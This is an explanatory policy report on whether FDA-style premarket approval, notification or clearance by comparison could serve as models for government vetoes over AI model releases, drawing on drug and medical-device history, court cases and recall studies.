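# Premarket approval and premarket notification as models for government vetoes over AI releases

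## What separates premarket approval from premarket notification?

Some products can do enough harm that governments check them before anyone can buy them. In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's permission to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor, and it must notify an agency before manufacturing a new industrial chemical. Since at least 2017, lawyers, researchers and officials have debated whether similar rules should govern the release of powerful AI models.

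Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until an agency has decided that the product meets a legal standard. Under premarket notification, the company must tell the agency before selling, and may sell unless the agency acts in time. The paperwork can be much the same, but an agency that does nothing keeps the product off the market only under approval.

Congress has tried both premarket notification and premarket approval for drugs, after a period with neither. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 set minimum requirements for purity and labelling but required no check before sale. Its only sanctions were forfeiture of the goods and criminal prosecution, according to papers in a U.S. Supreme Court drug case. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody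 had tested its toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models.

The following year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, published by the FDA, explains that an application took effect automatically if the agency did not intervene within 60 days. Congress reversed that default in 1962, and a new drug has since needed the FDA's affirmative approval. The agency must reject an application that lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973).

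### Four designs

Four questions are enough to sort these laws: may the company sell while the agency is silent, who must produce evidence, what must the evidence show, and who must act to stop a sale? The answers can vary independently. The 1938 law required the company to produce evidence of safety, as an approval law would, but allowed it to sell if the agency stayed silent. Another notification law might require little more than a description of the product and leave the agency to find its own grounds for objecting.

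Two further designs should be considered alongside approval and notification. One is clearance by comparison, which the FDA uses for many medical devices. The maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one already lawfully on sale, called its predicate. Device law misleadingly calls this route "premarket notification", although the maker must wait for an FDA letter that finds the device equivalent and clears it for sale. The same confusion appears in AI policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, suggested in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) that premarket notification on the FDA's device model could suit AI systems of limited risk. In this report's terms, that is clearance, and the company would have to wait for an answer.

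The other design gives the agency only postmarket powers. It can order a recall, suspend sales or go to court after the product is released. This was the position in 1906. Most regulators with a premarket gate also have postmarket powers, though these may be a weak substitute for the gate. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, found that the FDA's ability to act and its record of success both drop significantly once a product has entered the market.

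| Design | May the company sell while the agency is silent? | Who must produce evidence? | What must the evidence show? | Who must act to stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | No | The company | That the product meets a legal standard, such as safety and effectiveness | No one; sales cannot begin without a decision |
| Premarket notification | Yes, once the waiting period ends | The company files what the law asks for; the agency often has to justify an objection | Varies, from a bare description to evidence of safety | The agency, before the deadline |
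| Clearance by comparison | No | The company | That the product is equivalent to one already lawfully sold | No one; sales cannot begin without a decision |
| Postmarket powers alone | Yes, from the first day | The agency | That the product breaks the law or causes harm | The agency, after sales have begun |

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Wrongful approval lets a harmful product through, and wrongful refusal stops or delays a good one. These plain names are safer than "Type I" and "Type II" errors, which writers on drug policy often use but define in opposite ways. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, uses "Type I" for allowing a harmful drug, while Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, uses it for rejecting a safe one.

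The default outcome when an agency doesn't act determines which error it will tend to make when overloaded. If products stay off the market until the agency acts, a backlog produces wrongful refusals, because delaying a product that should be approved counts as refusing it. If products can go on the market unless the agency objects, a backlog produces wrongful approvals.

How cautious should a reviewer be, then? A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a product is harmful. Let *A* be the cost of approving a harmful product and *R* the cost of refusing a good one. Approval has an expected cost of *pA*, refusal one of (1 − *p*)*R*, so the reviewer should approve only when

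*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If wrongly approving a product does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the reviewer should approve any product that is more likely to be good than harmful. If wrongful approval does nine times as much harm, the reviewer should approve a product only if the probability that it is harmful is below 10%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) applied a version of this trade-off to clinical trials, looking for the trial design that minimises the expected harm from the approval decision. The right level of caution varies by product because the harm from each error does.

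Reviewers also face public reaction, and the public sees wrongful approvals more readily. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide had known victims and dates, and a laboratory could identify the cause. A patient who dies while a useful drug awaits review usually doesn't know the drug exists, and neither does the family. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts too much weight on errors of commission, partly to avoid blame. A reviewer who does this acts as if *R* in the formula were smaller than it is. Halving *R* in the nine-to-one example lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%.

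The critics have a point here, but they tend to overstate it. Patients can organise, and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concedes that people with AIDS did. Companies know exactly what a refusal costs them and say so loudly. Some wrongful approvals are just as hard to see as wrongful refusals, because a drug that is safe but doesn't work leaves no obvious victims. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had let through between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it found that about a third were ineffective. That review began in 1966 and was not quite finished in 1984.

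The thalidomide case illustrates both the pressure and the default. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin, despite intense pressure from the firm. The 60-day rule was still in force, so Merrell could have lawfully sold the drug if the FDA had done nothing. By the autumn of 1961 foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies worldwide.

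Even so, the drug reached nearly 20,000 American patients, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) explains that under the 1938 law, doctors could give a new drug to any number of patients as long as they called the work an experiment. The FDA could block sales but not these experiments, so Merrell was able to distribute the drug through doctors.

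### What counts as releasing a model

An AI company has more ways around such a gate than Merrell had. It can use a model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that shape the model's behaviour, without selling anything in the ordinary sense.

AI companies usually release a model by letting customers send requests to it on the company's own servers, without giving them the weights. The company can add safeguards later, switch the model off, or limit access to selected partners, so that some outsiders can use the model but the general public cannot. In 2026, Anthropic gave only a small group of technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported.

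An order to withdraw a model does little, however, once the developer has published its weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tutt noted early on that a company can give away an algorithm's code, and that others can then use it in ways its author never imagined.

Finally, a company can use a model internally to write software or do research. A rule that covers only sales would not cover this use. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, first on its list of challenges for an approval regime, and proposes requiring the regulator's permission before training starts. That would be a far wider power than a veto over public release. What a veto over release would stop therefore depends on how "release" is defined.

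### Testing that informs and testing that binds

A release veto is a government's legal power to stop a release or set conditions on it. Government testing alone is not a veto. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main civilian body for testing AI models, announced agreements to evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such testing can reveal a dangerous capability and give the developer a reason to fix it, but a developer that releases the model anyway breaks no law. On the four questions above, this testing falls short even of premarket notification, because the agency has no deadline for objecting and no power to enforce an objection.

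In practice, the two may be hard to tell apart. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026, reportedly told President Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime (Fortune, 2026). The worry is reasonable, because a developer that wants government contracts or good relations with officials might treat an unfavourable report as an order. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the government's framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. But informal pressure, unlike a legal veto, may leave the company without a standard to meet or a decision to challenge in court.

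It also matters who learns the test results. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) contrasts this with a draft order of May 2026 under which the National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations of AI models. The agency would have learned what a model could do, but the model's customers would not have.

### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

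In 2017 Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, argued for a new federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Developers would first have to show that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use, and take steps against misuse. Most algorithms would not have needed review. Tutt argued that the algorithms that worried him are opaque even to experts, that courts would struggle to trace harm back to a responsible person, and that some failures could be grave. He also argued that drug law had developed in response to disasters, and that Congress could regulate algorithms before a disaster happened.

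His examples were specific products. The maker of a self-driving car might have to show with 95% confidence that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he took from human drivers' record. The agency could also approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only. This works because a car has a known use and its safety can be compared with that of human drivers. A frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, has no single use and no obvious baseline.

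By 2023, the proposal had shifted to those models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing was likely to cause technological stagnation.

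In 2024, the AI Now Institute called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether the United States needed a new agency. It judged that FDA-style review translates best to particular applications, where someone can check whether a product works. For the general-purpose models underneath, it thought identifying the possible harms in advance might be intractable. It still considered approval before sale potentially the strongest point at which to intervene, because that is when a company has the most reason to comply. It also stressed that the FDA asks for evidence of benefit as well as safety, which AI debates tend to overlook.

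On May 6, 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which future models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, that is premarket approval, in which the developer must prove the model is safe and cannot release it if the regulator doesn't respond. Hassett did not mention effectiveness, which drug makers have also had to show since 1962.

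Others in and around the administration immediately distanced themselves from the idea. Sacks responded on the same network that the real problem was that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced cyber capabilities. He explicitly rejected the label in June, days after Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. With an "FDA for AI", Sacks said, "we could lose this AI race to China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. But in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

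## How does the FDA approve some medical devices and clear others?

Medical devices make a better case study than drugs, which Hassett compared with AI models, because the FDA approves some devices and clears others. Congress created this system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk.

Class I is for low-risk products, nearly all of which can be sold without notifying the FDA first. *AI and Health Care*, a case for lighter review from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives toothbrushes and scalpels as examples. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, and usually requires clearance. Class III is for the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves, and usually requires premarket approval (PMA). A new type of device starts in class III automatically, even if it looks harmless. It needs a PMA unless the FDA finds it equivalent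 to an older device or moves it to a lower class.

The maker's stated purpose for a product helps determine whether it counts as a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs to. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Millions of people nevertheless take health questions to general-purpose chatbots. The Cato Institute points out that these chatbots fall outside the FDA's authority because their developers do not intend them for medical use, and complains that developers therefore avoid making them better at medicine. A regulator with a veto over AI releases would miss much of what people do with frontier models if it sorted them by their stated purpose.

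### Premarket approval: a balloon catheter

In 1994 the FDA approved Medtronic's Evergreen Balloon Catheter, a class III device. Doctors threaded it into a clogged coronary artery and inflated the balloon to widen the passage. To get approval, a company must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that its device is safe and effective.

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 860.7, defines "safe" and "effective." A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target patients. A balloon that occasionally bursts can meet this standard if it helps enough patients who have no better option.

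The same regulation requires "valid scientific evidence". This includes well-controlled trials, but also partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Qualified experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from the evidence that the device is safe and effective. Isolated case reports, random experience and unsupported opinions do not qualify, though the FDA may still use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

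For most class III devices the evidence includes clinical trials. A company needs permission to run those too, but the FDA can grant it simply by not objecting. If an ethics board agrees, the company may begin a trial of a risky device 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. The FDA therefore uses a notification model for experiments on a limited number of patients and an approval model for general sale.

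Companies can also find out in advance what evidence they will need. According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, an applicant may ask for a "determination" meeting early in development, after which the agency states in writing what type of evidence will show effectiveness. The FDA is bound by that statement unless following it would be contrary to public health. This protects a company from running an expensive trial and then learning that the reviewers wanted a different one.

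The review itself then runs as follows:

1. Within 45 days of receiving the application, the FDA decides whether it is complete enough to review. If so, a 180-day clock runs from the day the complete application arrived.
2. Specialists examine the laboratory, animal and clinical studies. The FDA also audits the clinical data and may inspect the factory. It can refuse approval if the company keeps its inspectors out.
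3. The FDA generally sends a first-of-a-kind device to an advisory panel of outside experts, who meet in public and make a recommendation. The agency can reject their advice.
4. The FDA approves the device, denies approval, or sends a letter that tells the company what stands in the way.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. According to the FDA's *PMA Application Contents*, the company must explain in its application why its data count as valid scientific evidence and discuss the device's risks and benefits. The agency may also use evidence from other sources.

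Approval usually comes with conditions. The company must report injuries and malfunctions, file annual reports and seek further approval for certain changes to the device. The FDA can also require a new study after approval, limit the device to prescription use or restrict who may be trained to use it. It can withdraw approval if the company does not meet the conditions. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each approval, including adverse effects.

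The FDA now rarely sends applications to advisory panels. The *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) lists 67 applications that the agency accepted for full review from its 2024 fiscal year (October 2023 to September 2024). Only three were on the longer timetable for panel review. Once the FDA understands a type of device, it normally reviews later ones without a panel. AI regulators might find it harder to do without panels, because each generation of frontier models can have capabilities that reviewers have never assessed.

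### Clearance: a pacemaker lead

Another Medtronic product, the Model 4011 pacemaker lead, went through the shorter process. A lead is the wire that carries electrical pulses from the pacemaker to the heart. In October 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell the lead as "substantially equivalent" to leads already on the market. The FDA agreed on November 30, but added that its finding was not an endorsement of the lead's safety.

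The lead was in class III, like the balloon catheter. But Congress had allowed class III devices from before the 1976 law, and their equivalents, to be sold until the FDA required approval applications for them. Today clearance is mainly for class II devices. Companies call it "510(k)", after the section of the law that requires the notification.

The maker chooses its own predicate, which can be a device that was lawfully on sale before May 28, 1976, one that the FDA has since cleared, or one that the agency has placed in a lower class. It cannot pick a device that needs premarket approval. It may cite several predicates, but under FDA guidance it may not rely on one for intended use and another for technology.

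Reviewers then work through a series of questions:

1. Is the predicate a lawful one?
2. Does the new device have the same intended use? If not, it is not equivalent.
3. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the device is not equivalent.
5. If they do not, do acceptable tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

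Suppose a maker changes the insulation on a pacemaker lead and uses the old lead as the predicate. The old insulation could also have cracked, so the maker can address that risk by testing the two leads side by side. If the new lead also released a drug into the heart, reviewers would have to ask about doses and side effects. Those issues never arose for the old lead, so the comparison would fail at the fourth question.

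Robert Kim, a legal scholar, objects to using this test for AI. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that some 96% of AI-enabled medical devices reached the market through it, and argues that the idea of equivalence does not fit machine learning. Kim overstates his case when he describes the route as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, since the fifth question can require extensive performance data, sometimes including clinical data. But the data only have to show that the device matches its predicate, and the test does not establish that the predicate was safe. The next section covers studies of recalls that show how much this matters.

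The misleading name "premarket notification" comes from section 510(k), which requires the maker only to report to the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device. The maker still has to wait for an answer, because another rule keeps a new device in class III until the FDA finds it equivalent, and selling a device in that class without premarket approval is illegal. Clearance therefore falls between pure approval and pure notification. It bars sales by default, as approval does, but requires less evidence.

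### When there is no predicate

Some new devices are low-risk but have no existing device to be compared with. Until 1997, their makers had to seek full premarket approval. Congress then created the De Novo route, and since 2012 makers have been able to apply for it directly. The maker must show that the FDA's general rules for devices, plus any special rules for this type, are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new class I or class II category, and the device can serve as a predicate for later devices.

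In April 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to interpret them. The company tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease, and 90% of those who did not. In 2020 the FDA cleared a competing program, EyeArt, which used IDx-DR as its predicate.

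The FDA's De Novo pathway could be a useful model for AI. The first developer of a new kind of system would have to make a full case for releasing it, and the regulator would use what it learned to write rules for similar systems. The hard part would be deciding whether a later system was similar enough for those rules to apply.

### Fees, times and numbers

| | Premarket approval | De Novo | 510(k) clearance |
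|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fee from October 2026 | $636,732 | $191,020 | $28,653 |
| Average FDA staff hours per review, fiscal 2025 | 2,077 | 717 | 104 |
| FDA's target, in days on its own clock | 180, or 320 with a panel | 150 | 90 |
| Average total days to a decision, fiscal 2024 applications | 320 without a panel | 248 | 144 |
| Of which, days waiting for the company | 149 | 126 | 69 |
| Devices authorised in 2025 | 41 | 27 | 3,238 |

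A company pays about 22 times as much to apply for approval as for clearance under the latest rates in the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, though small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee on each route. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows a similar difference in work, with the average approval review taking 20 times as many staff hours as the average clearance review. The approval figures for hours and days also include reviews of some major changes to devices the FDA had already approved.

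Companies wait much longer than the official review times suggest, because the clock stops whenever the FDA asks them for more information. These pauses made up about half the total time on all three routes. The FDA almost always meets its targets, often with no time to spare. Of the 2024 applications for approval that needed no panel, at least two in five took exactly 180 days on the agency's clock or slightly more. Deadlines evidently affect how reviewers work, even though missing one would not let the product onto the market.

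Other counts make approval look slower. MedTech Dive (2026) reported an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, which found that FDA approvals in the first half of 2026 took an average of nearly 599 days, up from about 402 in 2025. A few extreme cases raised the 2026 average. BTIG also counted only devices that won approval, whereas the FDA's 320-day average covers the time to its first formal decision, which may be a letter refusing approval for the time being.

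The Cato Institute argues that delays like these make FDA review a poor fit for AI, because companies release new models every few months and a product will probably be out of date by the time it is approved. This objection is serious for approval but weaker for clearance, where a fifth of the 2024 decisions came within 58 days.

Nearly all new devices go through clearance, which takes less staff time than approval. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, searched FDA records for 2025 and found 79 clearances for every approval of a new device. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* counts 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests in fiscal 2025. The FDA can review some devices thoroughly only because it gives most of them a lighter review. If each of those 510(k) submissions took the 2,077 hours that an approval takes, they would need more than 8 million staff hours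 a year.

Success rates also differ. Among the 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024 that reached a formal decision, the FDA found 95% equivalent to a predicate. That figure excludes submissions from companies that withdrew or stopped responding, and clearances made up 83% of all submissions accepted for review. The FDA granted only 29 of 72 De Novo requests, or 40%, so makers of novel devices have a strong reason to present a new product as a version of an old one.

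### Approval as a shield against lawsuits

The route can also affect whether injured patients can sue. The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The US Supreme Court has ruled on whether this clause blocks injured patients' lawsuits, and it reached different answers for the two Medtronic devices.

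Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker's lead failed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that clearance assesses equivalence rather than safety, so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. It also found the agency's general rules on manufacturing and labelling too broad to displace state law. The Court cited figures from a 1987 congressional hearing, which showed that the FDA took an average of 1,200 hours to review an application for approval and 20 hours to review a 510(k) notification.

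In 1996, Medtronic's Evergreen catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery, which the label warned against, and had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocked his claims about the catheter's design and labelling. The FDA had examined this device and found it safe and effective, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. A jury that found the design defective would in effect impose a requirement different from the FDA's. The Court also worried that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

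FDA approval does not protect a device's maker from every lawsuit. A patient can still sue the maker for breaking the FDA's requirements, for example by departing from the approved design, if state law imposes a matching duty. The maker of a cleared device can also gain some protection if the FDA has set detailed rules for that type of product. Courts have blocked some suits over tampon warnings for this reason.

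Since 1987, the time needed for clearance has risen to about five times the Court's figure, and the ratio of approval hours to clearance hours has fallen from 60 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The legal distinction remains because it depends on the question the FDA answers, and clearance still involves comparing a device with a predicate, even though the review takes longer.

Approval alone does not provide this protection. Federal law has no similar clause for prescription drugs, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost her arm after an injection of an FDA-approved drug. If Congress required approval for AI models, it would have to decide separately whether approval protected developers from lawsuits.

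There is a reasonable case for protecting developers from lawsuits after approval. They would have more reason to cooperate with a demanding review if it gave them legal certainty, and an agency can weigh a model's benefits to all its users, which a jury cannot. But if a model is wrongly approved, this protection may leave victims without compensation. It also removes a check on the reviewer, since lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents that the agency never saw. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court blocked even state-law claims that a company had deceived the FDA to get its device onto the market.

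*Riegel* suggests a sensible limit on how far approval should protect an AI developer from lawsuits. The Court protected Medtronic because the FDA had reviewed the whole device for a defined use and then held the company to that design. If an AI regulator tested a model only for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, its approval would be no reason to block a lawsuit over dangerous medical advice. The protection could cover only the risks and the model version that the regulator examined, and end if the developer had withheld evidence. Congress would also need to word the law carefully, because the device clause displaces state safety laws as well as lawsuits, and a copy of it could displace state laws on AI.

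## What happens when products are cleared by comparison with older ones?

The FDA's finding that a device matches its predicate is reassuring only if someone once checked the predicate. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, found that predicates had often never been checked.

The FDA asked an Institute of Medicine committee whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation. The committee's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), traces the route's weakness to the way devices on sale in 1976 were classified. Advisory panels sorted them by the risks of each type, without assessing individual products. Companies won clearance for new devices by showing that they matched these older ones, and later devices were cleared by comparison with the newer ones. A device can therefore reach patients today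 even though the FDA never judged the safety of any earlier device in the chain. The committee concluded that clearance could not become a test of safety while its standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA to stop investing in the route and to gather the information Congress would need to replace it. The agency and the industry disagreed (FDAnews, *IOM: FDA Should Abandon 510(k) But Agency, Industry Disagree*, 2011), and the route survived.

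The same committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis. It had some confidence in many of the older devices because doctors had used them for decades. But it also found the data on devices after sale too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, which weakens that reassurance.

### Recall counts and recall rates

Without better data, researchers have mostly studied recalls. The FDA's most serious recalls, called Class I, are for defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. (Class I *devices* are the least risky ones.) In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) looked up how 113 devices recalled in this category between 2005 and 2009 had reached the market. The FDA had cleared 80 of them (71%) and approved 21 (19%), and another eight were exempt from review. They concluded that the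 system needed reform.

These counts don't show which route is more likely to let through a dangerous device, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. Figures in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, imply that from 2003 to 2007 the agency cleared about 12,100 submissions and granted about 170 original approvals. Clearance accounted for nearly 99% of those decisions but only 71% of the high-risk recalls in roughly the same years.

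Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for every device that the FDA had cleared or originally approved between 2008 and 2017. They calculated rates that accounted for how long each device had been on sale and found that approved devices had a higher risk of recall than cleared ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

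| | Cleared devices | Approved devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all recalls | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| At least one recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| At least one Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The law reserves approval for the riskiest products, and the FDA watches them more closely after sale, so their higher recall rate doesn't show that approval makes devices more dangerous. The FDA's record-keeping also inflates that rate. The agency lists a recall under the original approval even if a later modification caused the fault, and a single approval can cover dozens of modifications. A cleared device that changes significantly needs a new 510(k), so it counts as a new device. A fair test would compare similar devices that took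 different routes, but such pairs are rare because the law sorts devices by risk.

Still, the rates support the usual defence of clearance, that it is cheap and quick and that few cleared devices turn out to be seriously dangerous. *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls* reports that an FDA spokeswoman called Zuckerman's 80 recalls a small number in perspective. The risk is lower still for some products. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices.

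Full approval would not prevent every recall. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Maisel, 2011) attributed 29% of recalls of cleared devices to manufacturing errors, which a clinical trial of a well-made sample would not reveal. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35% of 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023 later had serious recalls. The main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months, while recalls came a median of 2.6 years after approval. Putting every device through approval would take millions of extra staff hours and still miss many faults.

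Clearance therefore seems defensible for small changes to products that doctors already understand. Its weakness is that nobody adds the small changes up.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The ASR XL was an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, their predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) reports that this ancestry spanned five decades. The ASR XL combined three design features from separate earlier devices. Because DePuy could point to a predicate for each feature, the FDA cleared the combination without a clinical trial, but the finished hip shed metal particles into patients' bodies.

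The problem emerged only after the implants were on sale. In 2007, Australia's national register of joint replacements reported unusually many repeat operations, according to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy recalled the ASR range in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received an ASR implant, either the full hip replacement or a related version that resurfaces the joint, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian figures showing that 10.9% of the resurfacing implants needed another operation within five years, compared with 4% of rival products.

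In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hip replacements, including those already on sale. Manufacturers had to stop selling them until they were approved. This permanently ended the clearance of these hips by comparison with older ones, but it came almost six years after the recall.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg call this kind of drift "predicate creep". Their example is the da Vinci Si surgical robot, whose ancestry contains 50 devices in 15 FDA product categories, including those for operating tables and surgical sponges. They accept that laboratory testing usually keeps small amounts of creep safe. But outsiders often can't check that testing. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices, and found no clinical data for any of them in the FDA's public summaries.

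### Recalled predicates

UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a company may lawfully use a recalled device as a predicate if the recall was voluntary, unless the FDA ordered the device off the market or a court found it misbranded.

Two 2023 studies in the medical journal *JAMA* measured the consequences. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices cleared by comparison with a recalled device had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall as matched devices with other predicates.

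In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) studied a broader sample of devices, the 35,176 cleared between 2003 and 2018, and also counted the less serious Class II recalls. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had been recalled. The figure was about nine percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. Recalls were also slightly more common among devices that cited many predicates, and slightly less common among devices whose newest predicate was older.

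Neither study proves that a bad predicate causes a bad device. A company often uses its own earlier product as the predicate, so a shared factory, supplier or design team may explain why both were recalled. A regulator can still treat a recalled predicate as a warning. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the broader study, says in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that the route "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance on risky submissions.

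### AI-enabled devices

The FDA has cleared most AI-enabled devices without a new clinical trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 devices on the agency's list in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices, but many of these studies used existing patient records. They reported that there had been no such study for another 24%, and gave no information for the rest. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial.

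The list had grown to 1,357 by December 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked just 34 of these to registered trials, and three to a trial that measured patient outcomes. The title is a little unfair. The search relied on links in FDA summaries and could have missed trials, and a test on stored scans with known diagnoses is good evidence that software reads scans accurately, though not that patients live longer.

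It is less clear whether the missing studies lead to recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had recalls, and that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of one. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Windecker's 903 devices. Companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware, removed much of that gap. The estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both estimates was far larger than the difference between them.

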